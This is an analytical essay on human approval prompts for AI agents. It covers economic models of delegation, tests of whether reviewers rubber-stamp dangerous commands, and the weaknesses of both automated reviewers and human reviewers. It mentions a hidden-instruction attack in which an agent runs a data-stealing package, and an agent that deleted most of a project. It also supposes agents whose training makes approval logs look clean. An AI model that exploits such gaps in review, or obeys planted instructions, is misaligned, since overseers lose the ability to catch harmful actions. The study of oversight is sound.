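In the model, the owner and the buyer deal only with each other. When the owner uses an AI agent, another company has already trained it, written the approval prompts and chosen which actions need approval. That company has its own interests, so even an agent with no self-interest could serve someone other than its user. Kolt notes that for-profit companies build the most advanced agents, and that an agent could use a customer's confidential information to create marketing or train new models without the customer asking for either.

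The developer also influences how the agent interprets its instructions. No instruction covers every case, as the six late boards showed, and economists call an agreement with such gaps an incomplete contract. A human buyer fills the gaps with custom, common sense and what he knows of his employer. The American legal rules that Kolt cites require him, as an agent, to make a reasonable inference about what the principal wants, and in some circumstances to ask.

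An AI agent has to fill the same gaps in its owner's instructions, but it relies on its training to do so, and that training is based on another incomplete contract. Hadfield and Koh compare the reward that a developer specifies to a contract between the developer and the AI, which also unavoidably leaves things out. Park describes a related arrangement, "stacked delegation", in which a firm delegates judgment to a system whose limits an outside vendor has set. The firm can change its prompts and procedures, but it can't undo the training.

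One could keep the two-party model by treating the developer and the agent as a single subordinate, like a staffing agency and the temp it sends. This works well enough for the decision to approve. The parameter α then measures how well the pair's proposals serve the owner, whether the bad ones result from error, training or commercial interest.

The model fits the review of an agent's actions less well. The basic model takes as given how much effort review takes the owner, and a subordinate can at most withhold information that would make it easier. An AI agent's developer decides what the prompts display, how many there are and what happens by default, so it largely determines how much effort review takes for every user at once. The developer has a reason to keep prompts short and few, because customers pay for an agent that saves them time, but a run of fraudulent payments would hurt its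 business.

Aghion and Tirole briefly discuss subordinates with several principals whose aims differ. Who has real authority then depends on how closely everyone's aims agree and on the rules for settling disputes, such as whether each principal has a veto. An AI agent's developer and owner both have something like a veto, because the developer can train the agent to refuse a task and the owner can refuse a payment. But only the developer can change how the agent searches for options.

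Review is hard partly because of the work itself. Kolt expects highly capable agents to be hard to monitor because they may act faster and on a larger scale than any person can follow. Their work can also be hard to judge, as with business decisions for an online store. People often use an agent because they lack a skill, and without it they can't easily check the result. Kolt adds that monitoring finds problems but doesn't prevent or punish them. This fairly describes audits and logs, but an approval prompt appears before the action, so an owner who finds a problem can still stop the action.

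### When the person's effort falls

So far the AI has been the subordinate. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the same model but makes a person the subordinate. A firm has an employee and an AI working on the same decision and must choose which has the final say. One example is a self-driving truck with a driver aboard. The driver may want to go through a friend's town for lunch, but may also handle unusual roadworks better than the AI.

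The letters change meaning slightly. E is now the chance that the AI finds the option that is best for the firm, and it costs no effort. The employee's effort, e, is the chance that the employee's own search succeeds. α measures how well the employee's favorite serves the firm, and β how well the firm's favorite serves the employee. If the employee has the final say, effort satisfies

(1 − Eβ)b = g′(e)

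If the AI has it, the condition is

(1 − E)b = g′(e)

The employee works less as the AI improves, whoever has the final say, and Athey and colleagues ask whether people might "fall asleep at the wheel." When the AI decides, the employee's search matters only if the AI has found nothing. The employee has more reason to search when making the decision, because a successful search then always counts, but having a good AI to fall back on still weakens that incentive.

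This can make a better AI a worse investment. With α = 0.6 again, B = b = 1, and an effort cost of e²/2 for the employee, the employee's search always succeeds without an AI, and the firm earns 0.60. If the firm adds an AI that has the final say and succeeds one time in six, the employee's success rate drops to 5/6 and the firm earns 0.583. The firm gets back to 0.60 only when the AI succeeds one time in three, so any AI less reliable than that is worse than none, even if it is free. A perfect AI would earn the firm 1 and make the employee's search unnecessary.

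Whether the firm should want the best AI available depends on how much the employee's effort changes in response. Athey and colleagues sort the possibilities into four types.

| Type of AI | Who has the final say | What the firm wants | When it suits the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | AI | The best AI available | The AI is highly reliable and unbiased |
| Augmentation | Employee | The best AI available | The AI is fairly weak, the employee's aims are close to the firm's, and effort reacts little to the AI's quality |
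| Unreliable | AI | An AI that succeeds less often than it could | The AI is fairly strong, the employee's aims are far from the firm's, and effort reacts strongly |
| Antagonistic | Employee | An AI with a bias that hurts the employee | The AI is fairly weak, the employee's aims are close to the firm's, and effort reacts strongly |

The antagonistic type works because the employee searches harder to avoid being left with the AI's choice. For example, a driver would keep looking at the map if a routing system kept sending him down roads he hated. The firm benefits from the bias only if it hurts the employee sufficiently more than it hurts the firm.

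Approval prompts put the person in the position of the employee who has the final say, which should encourage more effort than leaving the decision to the AI. The size of that advantage depends on β. A clerk who approves payments for a large company may have aims that differ from the company's. But the workshop owner's aims are the same as her company's, so the best option for the firm is also the best one for her, and β is 1. The two conditions are then identical, so having the right to decide gives her no more reason to look than if the AI decided for her.

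In Athey and colleagues' basic model, the AI either finds the right answer or offers none, so when the employee makes less effort, the firm loses only a chance to find something. The same drop in effort does more harm when an agent confidently proposes the wrong payment, because the human's search was also the only thing that might have caught the error. Deliberately using a worse AI is not a practical remedy for the workshop owner either. Athey and colleagues assume that the firm can choose how reliable its AI is and that the employee knows how reliable it is. The workshop owner buys whatever the developer sells and has to judge its reliability mostly from the PDFs she opened in one morning.

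## What counts as rubber-stamping and how to detect it

The workshop owner has allowed about thirty requests this morning. Her record would look the same whether she checked every one or clicked through them while talking on the phone. The difference is whether she would have refused a bad request, and she may not have received one. Aghion and Tirole say that an uninformed principal who accepts a proposal rubber-stamps it. Applied to approval prompts, this means that an approver is rubber-stamping if she would have approved the proposal even if it had been bad, because she lacked the information that would have led her to refuse.

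### Four approvers with identical records

Suppose four bookkeepers have each approved 100 payments that an AI agent proposed, and none of the payments had a serious fault. Ruth opened the files behind every payment and agreed with all 100 payments. Omar checked ten at random and approved the rest unread. Lena looked at none. Paul read everything and noticed that the agent had proposed paying a few invoices a week early, but he approved those too.

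If one payment were replaced with a transfer to a fraudster's account, anyone who opened the files would recognize the fraud. Ruth and Paul would refuse the transfer, Lena would approve it, and Omar would have a one in ten chance of catching it.

Omar rubber-stamped ninety payments and reviewed ten. Whether that is enough depends on how many of the payments are wrong. If the agent makes the same mistake on twenty of the 100, he has about a 90% chance of finding at least one, and he can then look for the others and correct them if the money is recoverable. But his method is nearly as weak as Lena's at catching a single fraudulent transfer.

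Paul is showing forbearance, because he knows what he is letting through. Aghion and Tirole describe a superior who similarly saves her interventions for important matters, to protect her subordinates' initiative, and they call this "different from rubber-stamping." Protecting initiative is hardly a reason to hold back with an AI agent, so Paul more likely thinks an early payment isn't worth an argument.

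The test needs a standard for what counts as bad. A bookkeeper who compares each sum with the order but ignores the account number would stop an overpayment but approve a payment to a fraudulent account, so she is rubber-stamping only with respect to fraud. People also disagree about which actions are bad. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a paper on guards for coding agents, treats "risky" as a subjective judgment that depends on context and the person's tolerance for risk.

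Careful people can also rubber-stamp. The owner could study the prompt for invoice 2207 for ten minutes and still approve it, because the prompt doesn't include the delivery note. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyzes 290 incident reports, gives the example of a prompt to run a Python setup script. The command looks routine, but it runs whatever code the script contains, so even someone who reads every character of the prompt approves it without knowing what it will do.

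### Trust and automation bias

Rubber-stamping isn't always a mistake. In the 1997 model, the uninformed principal is right to accept the agent's proposal. Similarly, an owner with good evidence that the agent's requests to open files are harmless is right not to study them. She is still rubber-stamping, because she would have allowed a harmful request of the same kind.

Trust differs from habit in how it responds to evidence. If Harlow Timber called to ask where its money was, an owner who relied on the agent's good record would start opening files, while one who clicked out of habit might not. Their approvals before the call would look the same. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust, because it may come from fatigue or a need to keep the work moving.

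Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's recommendation more weight than it deserves. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 experiment in which dermatologists, though trained to judge the cases themselves, became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. Lena lacks the information to refuse a bad payment, whereas a biased reviewer may have it on the screen and still reach the wrong conclusion. Both let harmful proposals through, but telling people to look more carefully helps the biased reviewer less, because that reviewer has already looked.

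### Why an approval rate proves little

Let h be the share of proposals that are harmful. The detection rate, D, is the share of harmful proposals that the approver refuses, and the false refusal rate, F, is the share of harmless ones that she refuses. Her refusals then consist of hD harmful proposals and (1 − h)F harmless ones, so

approval rate = 1 − hD − (1 − h)F

Suppose that 3% of proposals are harmful. Very different reviewers then produce the same figure.

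| Reviewer, with h = 3% | Detection rate | False refusal rate | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 97% |
| Catches half of the harmful proposals | 50% | 1.5% | 97% |
| Refuses 3% at random | 3% | 3% | 97% |
| Never refuses | 0% | 0% | 100% |

If 30 of 1,000 proposals are harmful, a perfect reviewer refuses exactly those 30. A reviewer who refuses 3% at random also refuses about 30, but on average only about one of them is harmful, so about 29 harmful proposals go ahead.

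More refusals don't necessarily mean better review. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a test of automated reviewers, pairs harmful commands with harmless twins. TS-Guard blocked 38.9% of all the commands it saw, but it stopped the harmful command in only 8.8% of the dangerous tasks and wrongly blocked the twin just as often. Caper blocked 12.8% of commands, but it stopped 84.3% of the harmful ones and only 1.0% of the twins.

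An approval rate becomes informative once somebody has measured h separately. An approver cannot have refused more harmful proposals than she refused in total, so D is at most the refusal rate divided by h. If an audit found that 10% of an agent's proposals were harmful, a person who approved 97% of them would have caught at most 30% of the harmful ones. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that build and test software, applies the same logic to conclude that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing it.

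For AI agents, h is probably small. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions that agents took through the company's programming interface and classified 0.8% as irreversible. That isn't an estimate of h, because some irreversible actions, such as most emails to customers, do no harm, and some reversible actions do a lot. But if h were that low, a perfect reviewer would approve more than 99% of proposals, and a person who approved 97% would be refusing too many.

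The same difficulty arises with human subordinates. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) studied more than 33,000 search warrant applications by Utah police. Excluding those that officers withdrew, judges approved 93% on the first attempt and 98% eventually. The researchers could not tell how many deserved approval because they had no independent measure of the applications' quality. They argue that the process is not a pure rubber stamp because judges regularly deny applications, and it would be odd for them to do so at random.

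The comparison between judges is more revealing. Some approved almost every application, while others in the same district approved less than 80%. If those judges received similar applications, h was the same for all of them, and the gap must come from differences in how many bad applications they caught or how many good ones they turned away. A company with several approvers could easily make the same comparison by assigning an agent's requests to them at random.

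### Why users reject plans but not prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approved 97% of Claude Code's approval prompts but rejected 39% of its plans. Anthropic took the high approval rate as a sign that many users click through prompts by reflex, and the rejection rate as a sign that they look harder at other kinds of request.

The gap alone doesn't establish rubber-stamping. If 3% of prompts and 39% of plans were bad, reviewers who made no mistakes would produce the same numbers. This is plausible because a plan covers a whole task, so it gives the user many more things to object to than a command to list the files in a folder. The user may also have settled the larger questions before a prompt appears.

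A refusal also means something different in each place. According to Anthropic's documentation, users who don't accept a plan select "No, keep planning" and say what to change, so many of the 39% may be requests for revision from people who were broadly satisfied. Utah's warrants show that a first refusal often isn't final, since about seven in ten of the applications that judges didn't approve at first were resubmitted and approved.

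The people and the stakes may differ as well. Users can switch Claude Code into its planning mode themselves, so those who see plans may be the ones who like to review. They also have a reason to read a plan, because approving it lets the agent start editing, often with few further prompts. Many users have standing rules that let common commands through without a prompt, and Anthropic found that half of command-line users had written at least one. The 97% therefore covers only the remaining prompts.

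One finding fits Anthropic's reading better. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the rest, 67% said so, a difference small enough to be chance. So a person can review an agent's code carefully and still pay little attention to its requests to act. But these are separate habits, and the survey gives no reason to think that the careful reviewers once read their approval prompts and then tired of it.

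### The test with 1,053 paid testers

Anthropic tested whether people would refuse to approve a clearly dangerous command. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were being evaluated in a coding study, not which behavior was being measured. They worked with Claude Code in an environment set up for the study, and partway through each session the text of one approval prompt was replaced with a dangerous command. The vendor recorded each answer. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran if a tester approved it.

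The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The company also reported that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that people approved and allowed six that people refused. By subtraction, the testers and the reviewer both rejected 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
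| Automated reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

So 110 commands, about one in ten, got past both the automated reviewer and the people. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes this kind of figure, the share of planted flaws that pass both AI monitors and human reviewers, as a standard measure of how well review works. Here the people caught only 5% of what the automated reviewer missed. They might do better in a product that showed them only a few doubtful cases.

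People also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when the command appeared. If the timing was random, the decline shows the effect of reviewing many prompts. If the command appeared after a set time, testers who rushed would have seen more prompts by then, and some of the decline would reflect differences between fast and slow testers.

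This is a much better measure of rubber-stamping than an approval rate because it tests the counterfactual directly, by giving a large group proposals known to be bad. Chance alone would move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way.

It is less clear how far the result applies to ordinary work. The testers had no code of their own at risk, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. People guarding their own company's database would probably refuse more often. But the testers knew that someone was assessing them, which tends to make people careful, and the commands were clearly dangerous. Reviewers who miss threats that obvious would have little chance of catching a subtler one like the payment to Harlow Timber.

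Each tester saw only one planted command, so the result describes the group but not any individual tester. Perhaps 143 testers read every prompt and the other 910 read none, or perhaps all of them read about one prompt in seven. An employer would choose better reviewers in the first case and change the prompts in the second.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless prompts. Without that number, a detection rate means little, because a person who refused everything would score 100%. If the testers refused ordinary prompts about as often as Claude Code's users do, roughly 3% of the time, then their 13.6% detection rate shows some ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, but the 5% rate late in a session is hardly better than refusing at random. Anthropic reported in an earlier post that the automated reviewer wrongly refused 0.4% of employees' real commands,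 so it probably didn't reach its 89% detection rate by blocking everything.

Anthropic also compared its own product with the alternative in a post announcing that the product would become the default, so it had a commercial reason to want a low figure for people and a high one for the reviewer. The choice of commands could affect both figures. For instance, commands that closely resembled the reviewer's list of forbidden actions would favor the reviewer. An outside vendor recorded the answers, which helps, but the commands may still not have been representative. The gap is too wide for moderate bias to reverse, but the exact 89% is less certain than the broad finding that most people in this setting approved a plainly dangerous command.

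The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that asking people to confirm every few steps won't produce safe behavior. He thought automated review was the better solution, but noted that it had still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. His main doubt was about the announcement's claim that no attack using hidden instructions had succeeded in an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned. He wanted more independent confirmation of this, and described an attack that he didn't see how any automated reviewer could stop, in which the agent follows a project's instructions to run an innocent-looking package that steals data.

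### Measuring it in practice

A company that deploys an agent can plant its own tests. The maker of the owner's accounting program could show her a payment with a changed account number and send no money if she approved it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) recommends planting errors where natural ones are too rare to measure, and compares them with the simulated emergencies that reactor operators face when they requalify. It also advises scoring both misses and false alarms. To measure false alarms on approval prompts, the program could sometimes show the owner a genuine change of account as well as the fraudulent one.

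Such tests measure only how well people catch the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. People who expect a test are also more attentive. That may be welcome, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends planted faults partly to keep reviewers in practice, but the results are then weak evidence about approvers nobody tests. A few tests also can't measure one person's detection rate precisely. An owner who catches one of ten planted payments could have a true detection rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. A bank with hundreds of payment clerks could learn far more from the same ten tests per person.

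Auditing past approvals doesn't require fake proposals. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests checking a sample of cases where the reviewer agreed with the machine. Suppose an approver allowed 970 proposals and refused 30. A colleague with time and full access to the files checks 200 of the approvals and finds 4 that should have been refused, which implies about 19 among the 970. If 10 of the 30 refusals were justified, there were about 29 bad proposals in total, and the approver caught roughly a third of them. This method works when errors are fairly common. If only one approval in a thousand is bad, a sample of 200 will usually contain none.

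Reading time is easier to collect, since software can record when a prompt appears and when the person answers. Short times can prove that review didn't happen, because nobody reads three hundred lines of code in four seconds. In Utah, de Figueiredo and colleagues found that judges took a median of three minutes per application and dealt with one in ten within a minute. These times are upper limits on reading time, because a document can sit open while the judge does something else. Before adjusting for other factors, the researchers also found no meaningful correlation between an application's length and the time a judge spent on it. That is more suspicious than a low average, because a longer document should take longer to read. A deployer could look for the same pattern in approvals of long commands or large payments.

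A long reading time is much weaker evidence, because the approver may have stepped away, or may have read closely and deferred to the agent anyway. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. A step can look harmless alone but cause harm in combination with earlier ones, and the approver can't see this by studying that step for longer.

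Companies can also count how often an approver overrules the agent, or how often someone later undoes an action she approved. The first count is the same as the refusal rate and has the weaknesses already described. The second comes closer to measuring missed errors, but it leaves out harm that nobody noticed and harm that nobody could undo, and it includes cases in which the user changed her mind. It also requires records, and only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they logged or audited their agents' actions. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) proposes examining the quality of overrides instead of merely counting them, and checking afterwards whether reviewers were able to change outcomes.

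Aghion and Tirole faced the same problem with firms and listed several ways to measure who has real authority. A researcher can give people questionnaires, as Wu and colleagues did, though respondents may not know or admit how little they read. A researcher can also check whose interests the decisions served. If the workshop kept buying from yards that suited the agent's developer and cost the owner more, that would be evidence that the owner lacked real authority, even if the log showed that the owner had approved every purchase. A third way is to look at whom suppliers try to persuade. If timber yards stopped phoning the owner and began writing their web pages for purchasing agents, that would suggest they thought the agent made the choice.

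Their list also includes counting how often a superior overrules subordinates, but they warn that the count must be corrected for self-censorship. A subordinate who knows that his favorite project will fail doesn't propose it. If the buyer expects the owner to reject the yard near his home, he recommends the one she would prefer, and she approves it. She might never refuse him in ten years and still control every purchase. In the formula, self-censorship reduces h, so a 100% approval rate is compatible with a perfect detection rate.

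Subordinates can also leave a proposal unchanged and choose who reviews it. Utah police officers told de Figueiredo and colleagues that they often held a warrant application back until a more favorable judge came on shift. Strict judges would then see fewer weak applications and refuse fewer, so they would look more lenient than they are. An AI agent could produce similar records without any strategy if its training had taught it to avoid proposing whatever users tend to refuse. Its owner would see a long run of approvals, and only planting a bad payment as a test would show whether she could still stop one.

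## Why people stop reviewing

If the workshop owner approved a planted bad payment, she would learn that her checking had failed but not why. She may have sensibly decided that reading each request takes more effort than it is worth. Or she may have meant to read it, but after thirty harmless requests she looked straight at the Allow button. Either way, the record would show the same quick approvals. Economists usually favor the first explanation and psychologists the second.

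### What a careful look is worth

Suppose that one in every 1,000 actions an agent proposes would cost the approver $200, and that reviewing each action carefully catches half of these. Each review saves her an average of 1/1,000 × 1/2 × $200, or $0.10. If a review takes thirty seconds and her time is worth $60 an hour, it costs her $0.50, for a net loss of $0.40. If the harmful action would cost $2,000 instead, a review saves her $1.00 on average and is worth the time. She breaks even when a harmful action would cost $1,000.

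She can't tell which kind of request she has without reading it. If nine in ten are $200 requests and one in ten is a $2,000 request, reading a random one is worth an average of 0.9 × $0.10 + 0.1 × $1.00 = $0.19. That is less than the $0.50 it costs her to read it, so she does best to approve everything unread, including the $2,000 requests that are worth reading. If the prompt made those requests obvious at a glance, she would read only them and gain $0.50 on each.

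Some requests take much longer to check. Invoice 2207 takes five minutes of the owner's time, worth $5. Even if her check caught every fraud, it would be worth that time only if more than about one in 760 invoices of that size were fraudulent. Ordinary mistakes may give her a better reason to look. If one invoice in 100 charges $570 for boards that never arrived, catching those alone saves her an average of $5.70 per check.

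### Why a better agent gets less checking

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, build a model around this calculation. A worker can do a task herself, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. They call her net gain from checking the verification surplus:

(1 − p) × V × φ(s) − C(s)

Here p is the chance that the AI's work is right, s is the effort she puts into checking, φ(s) is the chance that this effort catches an error, and C(s) is the cost to her of that effort. The value of catching an error is V = (b + ℓ)w − c, where b is her benefit if the task succeeds, ℓ is her loss if it fails, w is the chance that she gets it right when she redoes it, and c is the cost of redoing it. For an approver who only refuses a bad action, V is roughly the loss she avoids.

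A more reliable AI makes the first factor smaller. When p rises from 99% to 99.9%, the same amount of checking gains her only a tenth as much but takes just as long.

She catches the obvious errors in the first few seconds and fewer after that, so if the first second of checking isn't worth its cost, no later second is either, and she doesn't check at all. Whether the first second is worth it depends on how good she is at checking. Huang and colleagues often use the form φ(s) = 1 − exp(−ks), where k is that skill. Suppose s is measured in half-minutes, checking still costs $0.50 per half-minute, and one action in 1,000 causes a $1,000 loss. Checking is then worthwhile only if k is above 0.5.

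| Harmful actions she would catch in thirty seconds | Time she chooses to spend | Harmful actions she actually catches |
|---|---|---|
| 39% or fewer | None | 0% |
| 50% | 14 seconds | 28% |
| 60% | 20 seconds | 45% |

Two approvers with fairly similar skills can therefore end up far apart, because the weaker one has no reason to look.

In this example, checking rises smoothly from zero once skill passes the threshold. The model's sudden jumps occur when the worker decides whether to delegate. Her payoff is linear in the share of work she hands over, so she delegates everything or nothing, and a slight improvement in either the AI or her own checking skill can switch her from one to the other. An improvement in her checking skill sometimes does this before she can check well enough to maintain the quality her employer wants. The employer usually has more at stake in the result than she does,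 so she stops checking sooner than the employer would like.

A safer agent may not reduce the harm that gets through. Suppose a harmful action costs $2,000 and the approver would catch half of such actions if she spent thirty seconds checking each one. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, her best choice is to spend 44 seconds on each request. She catches 64% of the harmful ones, and about 36 in every 100,000 actions do damage. If the developer makes the agent three times safer, with one harmful action in 3,000, checking is no longer worth her time and she stops. About 33 in every 100,000 actions now do damage. She is better off, mainly because she saves 44 seconds on each request.

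Huang and colleagues show how to fit their model using one clinician's diagnoses of 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician got 17 right alone and 15 right with an AI's help, while the AI alone got 14. From this they infer that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors, although checking took roughly 60% as long as diagnosing from scratch. The drop from 17 to 15 could easily be due to chance, and they don't present the exercise as a test of the model. Still, it illustrates how people can spend a long time checking and catch few errors.

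In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect the incentive to skip review to grow. Computing keeps making agents' work cheaper, but checking it still takes human time. They argue that using unverified work will be "privately rational" for firms, because the firm keeps the savings while other people bear part of the harm. They also expect people to get worse at checking, because they learn to check by doing the routine work that agents are taking over.

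### When attention fails

The reasons so far don't depend on anyone making a mistake. But an approver can also try to review a bad action and miss the problem, even when it was well worth catching.

One cause is automation bias, which takes two forms. People overlook problems that the system fails to flag, and they act on its advice when it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes both in aviation and the monitoring of automated systems. The prompt for invoice 2207 encourages both errors, because it gives the owner no warning about the new account number and describes the invoice as matching the order.

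Another reason is habituation, the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring without consequence. Research on security warnings, which both *Let the Agent Do It?* and Wu and colleagues cite, finds that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. Because the thirty-first prompt looks like the previous thirty, the owner may click without deciding to ignore it, before she notices that this one moves money.

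People also tend to miss a larger share of the things they are searching for when those things are rare, such as weapons in airport luggage. They get used to answering that nothing is there, and they give up each search sooner. An approver who sees fifty prompts a working day would meet a one-in-1,000 action about once every four weeks. Stopping a search early is partly a sensible response to finding nothing, so the two explanations overlap here.

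### Experiments with money at stake

If people skip review because it isn't worth the effort to them, they should review more when someone pays them to be accurate, and less when they can rely on a better AI. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested the second prediction in an early, much-cited experiment. Each of 181 professional recruiters judged 44 job applications on mathematical ability alone, for a bonus of up to $20. The applications came from an international survey that had measured each person's skills, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Some recruiters worked alone. Others had an AI that was right 100%, about 85%, or about 75% of the time, and they knew which. Those with the 85% AI spent less time on each application than those with the 75% AI, followed its advice more often, and were slightly less accurate.

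This supports the idea that people make less effort when the AI is better, but it doesn't show that their attention fails. In Dell'Acqua's model, recruiters choose rationally when to look. Accuracy was also almost the same in the first and second halves of the main task, so the recruiters don't seem to have tired over its 32 decisions.

It is also doubtful that the lost effort did any harm. In a critical blog post, *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) calculated from Dell'Acqua's results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time alone, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. Blindly following the better AI would have scored about 85%, so the recruiters' main mistake was overruling it too often. The difference between the two AI groups was statistically significant only on a measure that combined accuracy with confidence, and barely so.

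Later researchers varied the financial incentives. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked about small visual details in films, chosen so that the AI would almost always be wrong, and let people decline to answer. In one experiment with 843 people, some participants won $0.10 for each right answer and lost $0.10 for each wrong one, with a reminder before every question.

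| | No money at stake | $0.10 won or lost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer, no AI | 32% | 41% |
| Declined to answer, AI available | 2% | 8% |
| Answered correctly, no AI | 28% | 27% |
| Answered correctly, AI available | 11% | 16% |

Money made people with access to the AI more careful, and they asked for its advice less often, on average 4.5 times in six questions instead of 5.3. But most of the deference remained. A wish to save effort can't explain it, because saying "I don't know" took no effort and cost nothing.

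People may also stop reviewing because they overestimate the AI's reliability. In an earlier experiment in the same series, people with access to the AI were about twice as confident in their answers as people without it, even with money at stake. It is reasonable to give an answer you are that sure of, so these participants may have weighed the odds properly but started from a badly wrong estimate of the AI's reliability. Similarly, an approver who overestimates p in the verification surplus will check too little, even if she is rational and attentive.

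Feedback should help with that problem. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning problems and an AI that was secretly either accurate or faulty. In their first study, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong. In a later study, they paid people for each correct answer and told them immediately how they had done. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), a publication of the business school where the study originated, people then overrode wrong advice far more often. A faulty AI still made them less accurate. Because the payments and feedback came together, the result doesn't show which helped.

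Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, varied the amount of work instead. They had 2,784 people check an AI's readings of emissions figures from company reports. People accepted more wrong figures when they had to correct each one they marked as wrong. This is good evidence for the explanation that people stop reviewing because it takes effort. Approval prompts have a similar imbalance, since Allow takes one click but Refuse often leaves the user to explain what the agent should do instead.

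A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect in the same experiment. A bonus also did not reduce over-reliance among the raters in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), though the paper cites earlier research in which higher pay did reduce it. The bonuses may have been too small to matter, or people may not be able to concentrate on demand. Beck and colleagues found that attitudes mattered more than money. Participants who were skeptical of AI caught more of its errors.

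Many of these participants were doing a stranger's task for a small fee. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four studies that found none used experts doing tasks that fitted their work, while five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the outcome. Much automation bias may therefore come from having little reason to check. But experts are also better at checking, so the comparison can't separate motivation from skill.

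*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports the experiment closest to an approval prompt. In it, 34 ordinary people approved or refused every action in a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. On average, participants refused about 60% of those seven and allowed 94% of the actions that the task required. By contrast, only 13.6% of Anthropic's testers refused the one dangerous command that each saw among many harmless prompts. The comparison is rough because the tasks and people differed, but both explanations predict a gap in that direction. When seven requests in 18 overreach, checking is more likely to be worth the effort, and the requests that should be refused are no longer rare.

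Yan's participants still approved 40% of the unrequested actions, even though the session had only 18 prompts. Some of those approvals were probably deliberate. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travelers would welcome. Twelve let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, which is harder to explain.

### What users of coding agents report

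Outside the laboratory, people do sort requests by risk. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them, and 21% approved by default (they could choose more than one answer). But 77% said they checked more carefully when an agent asked to write or delete files or gain higher privileges, much as the cost explanation predicts.

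A third of them had become less careful over time. They may have grown used to the requests, or they may have learned that their agents rarely do harm. The interviews contain hints of both explanations. One practitioner found it exhausting to pay attention to each request, while another said that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

The 203 developers in Wu and colleagues' survey, conducted in August and September 2026, distinguished less between types of request. 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, and the share was similar among careful code reviewers and the rest. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services.

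Other results from that survey are hard to explain by the effort that reviewing takes. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, but the two groups may differ in other ways. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported approving without close review more often than others, for six of the seven types of action. If people weighed the effort of reviewing against the risk, those with more to lose, or more reason to expect trouble, should check more. However, the respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and some may have been more candid than others.

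Supervision may take concentration as well as time. Half of the respondents both said that agents had reduced their workload and rated at least five of ten supervision activities, such as tracking changes across files, as very or extremely demanding. An approver who values both her concentration and her time has a higher threshold for looking than the $0.50 in the example.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 public reports of file damage and related weaknesses from February 2024 to March 2026, most of them from the code-hosting site GitHub. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of those, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. A few reports fall into both groups.

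Someone who switches off prompts makes a single decision, often to avoid hundreds of interruptions in a session. That looks more like a judgment about whether reviewing is worth the trouble than a lapse of attention, though it can be a bad judgment. One Cursor user turned off the tool's deletion protection so the agent could delete duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The user may have had a good reason to remove the protection for the first job but left it off for later ones.

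Uninformative prompts discourage review for a different reason. An approver who reads them for longer catches nothing more, so φ(s) stays near zero and the approver has no reason to try. But the reports can't show how often unread approval leads to harm, because people whose agents cause no damage have nothing to report.

### Telling the two explanations apart

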